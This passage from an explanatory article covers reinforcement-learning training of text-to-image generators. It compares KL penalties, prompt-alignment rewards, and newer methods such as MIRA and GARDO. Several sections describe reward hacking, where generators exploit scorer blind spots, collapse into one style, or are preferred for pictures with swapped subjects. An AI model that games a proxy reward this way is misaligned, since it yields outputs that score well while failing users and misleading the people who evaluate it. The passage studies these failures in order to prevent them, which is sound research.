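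For GenEval and text reading, the penalty prevented most of the damage to picture quality and barely lowered the final score, but it slowed training. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because stopping the unpenalised run early would have meant a lower reward. Gao and colleagues had found the two equivalent in language models, but they compared policies that had moved equally far from the original model, whereas Liu and colleagues compared generators that had reached similar rewards. The results therefore don't necessarily conflict.

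The human judges in Mao and colleagues' tests rated Flow-GRPO's picture quality less favorably than these automatic checks did. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that some prompts still led to reward hacking despite the penalty.

### Reward and variety

The PickScore run without a penalty had good quality scores, but its pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results. None of the checks in the table could detect this failure. Liu and colleagues say the penalty prevented it, and they illustrate this with pictures but give no measure of variety.

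Training for higher reward tends to reduce variety even if the scorer is perfect. If one picture of a wolf scores slightly higher than all others, a generator that maximises the average reward should draw that picture every time. The KL penalty counteracts this because the original generator gave many wolf pictures a reasonable probability, and no longer drawing them increases the divergence from it.

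Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety in other ways. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, so that the generator couldn't rely on a fixed set of weaknesses. Even with 95% switched off, the pictures collapsed into similar images. They then added a reward for differences between pictures, measured by LPIPS. The pictures became more varied, but their aesthetic score fell and some were overly stylised. Like the aesthetic score, a measure of variety is a proxy, and a generator can easily raise it by using strange styles.

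### What the training taught

A higher GenEval score could mean the generator learned something new or became more reliable at what it could already do. Zhang and Liu (2026) tested this in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* by making 32 pictures for each of 553 prompts not used in training. They counted a picture as correct only if it met every part of the prompt, with exactly the right number of objects.

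The table gives the share of single pictures that were correct and the share of prompts the original generator could be expected to solve at least once in 32 attempts. The last column shows how many attempts the original generator needed to match one attempt by the trained generator.

| Skill | Original, one attempt | Original, 32 attempts | Flow-GRPO, one attempt | Attempts needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
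| One object | 84% | 100% | 98% | 4 |
| Two objects | 50% | 99% | 95% | 10 |
| Counting | 55% | 99% | 94% | 8 |
| Colours | 71% | 96% | 89% | 5 |
| Position | 16% | 69% | 94% | More than 32 |
| Two coloured objects | 37% | 90% | 79% | 8 |

For the first four skills, the original generator could already solve almost every prompt given enough attempts. Zhang and Liu call this kind of gain *sharpening*. A developer could get much of it without training by generating several pictures per prompt and using the GenEval judge to choose one. With eight pictures, this recovered 90% of the gain on all the skills except position. This method leaves the generator unchanged, but it takes eight times as much computation for every prompt and can still select pictures that the judge overrates.

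On position, by contrast, the original generator failed all 32 attempts on 31 of the 100 prompts, including "a cup left of an umbrella". It could draw the objects, but when both appeared, it arranged them correctly only 5% of the time. After training, it solved these 31 prompts 93% of the time. Zhang and Liu call this kind of gain *unlocking*.

The generator can't learn the right arrangement for a prompt from a group of 24 failures. But according to Zhang and Liu, the same network handles every prompt and many position prompts failed for the same reason, so successes on some of them corrected the weakness for the rest.

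### What a limit can block

In Zhang and Liu's training runs, the generator first became more reliable on prompts it could already solve. After up to 26,000 pictures, the gain was about equal to allowing one extra attempt per prompt. The generator began to solve prompts that the original model had never solved only after 44,000 to 78,000 pictures of training on positions. Stopping training early to protect quality could therefore preserve the gains in reliability but prevent the generator from learning to solve new prompts.

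A KL penalty can also preserve the original model's mistakes. The original generator failed on four colour prompts in all 32 attempts. The version trained with the penalty solved only one of these prompts, while a version trained without it solved all four at least once. The penalised version never solved "a brown orange", for example, and kept colouring the fruit orange.

The prompt "a purple bear" is a less clear case. The penalised generator drew a purple toy, which the detector classified as a teddy bear and marked wrong. The unpenalised generator drew a bear that the detector classified as a bear. The penalty kept the score lower, but many users would have accepted the toy.

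Across all 553 prompts, the success rate was 91% with the penalty and 92% without it, so a moderate penalty did little to limit what the generator learned. A much stronger penalty would limit it more, because as β rises, the best policy approaches the reference model, including its inability to place a cup to the left of an umbrella.

### Changing where the limit applies

Two newer methods try to make the limit more precise. *MIRA* (2025) concerns systems that leave the generator unchanged and adjust the starting noise for each picture to raise its score. Developers can require the adjusted noise to look like ordinary random noise, but the generator can still turn such noise into a picture that has little to do with the prompt. *MIRA* therefore limits how far the picture itself departs from what the generator would normally produce.

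*GARDO* keeps the KL penalty but applies it mainly to pictures whose rewards seem unreliable, so the generator can learn more freely from pictures with more trustworthy rewards. It also replaces the reference model from time to time with a more recent version of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling a better generator back towards an outdated one. However, if the recent version has already learned an exploit, the penalty no longer discourages that exploit. The method also depends on recognising unreliable rewards, which is hard when several scorers share the same error.

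### The two remedies compared

A prompt-alignment term and a KL penalty protect against different failures.

| Problem | Prompt-alignment term | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes the generator drop the subject | Helps if the scorer notices | Helps if it is strong enough |
| Training distorts objects or reduces variety | Usually doesn't help | Helps if the original did better |
| The original generator can't follow the prompt | Can improve it | Can't improve it, and may slow improvement |

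The penalty can make up for a blind spot in the scorer only where the original generator was already good. With the earlier prompt "a dog chasing a cat", CLIP couldn't tell the right picture from one with the animals swapped, and the swapped picture scored 0.6 points higher. With β at 0.5, training on that score makes the swapped picture about 3.3 times as likely relative to the right one. If the original generator draws the right picture nine times as often as the swapped one, the right picture is still 2.7 times as common after training. But if the original draws both equally often, the swapped picture becomes 3.3 times as common as the right one.

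Rewarding a generator for matching the prompt can partly replace the penalty for moving away from the original model. *PRDP* used a penalty weight of 10 when it trained on the aesthetic score alone, but 0.00003 when it combined that score with PickScore and HPSv2, which both take the prompt into account. After allowing for the different scale of the combined reward, the penalty was about 17,000 times weaker relative to one aesthetic point. The combined reward still rose on all five sets of new prompts.

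The GenEval runs give the clearest reason to use both the reward and the penalty. GenEval measures how well pictures match their prompts, and training on it badly damaged picture quality without the penalty but hardly at all with it. Training on the reward made the generator follow prompts better than the original model could, and the penalty preserved picture quality, which the reward didn't measure.
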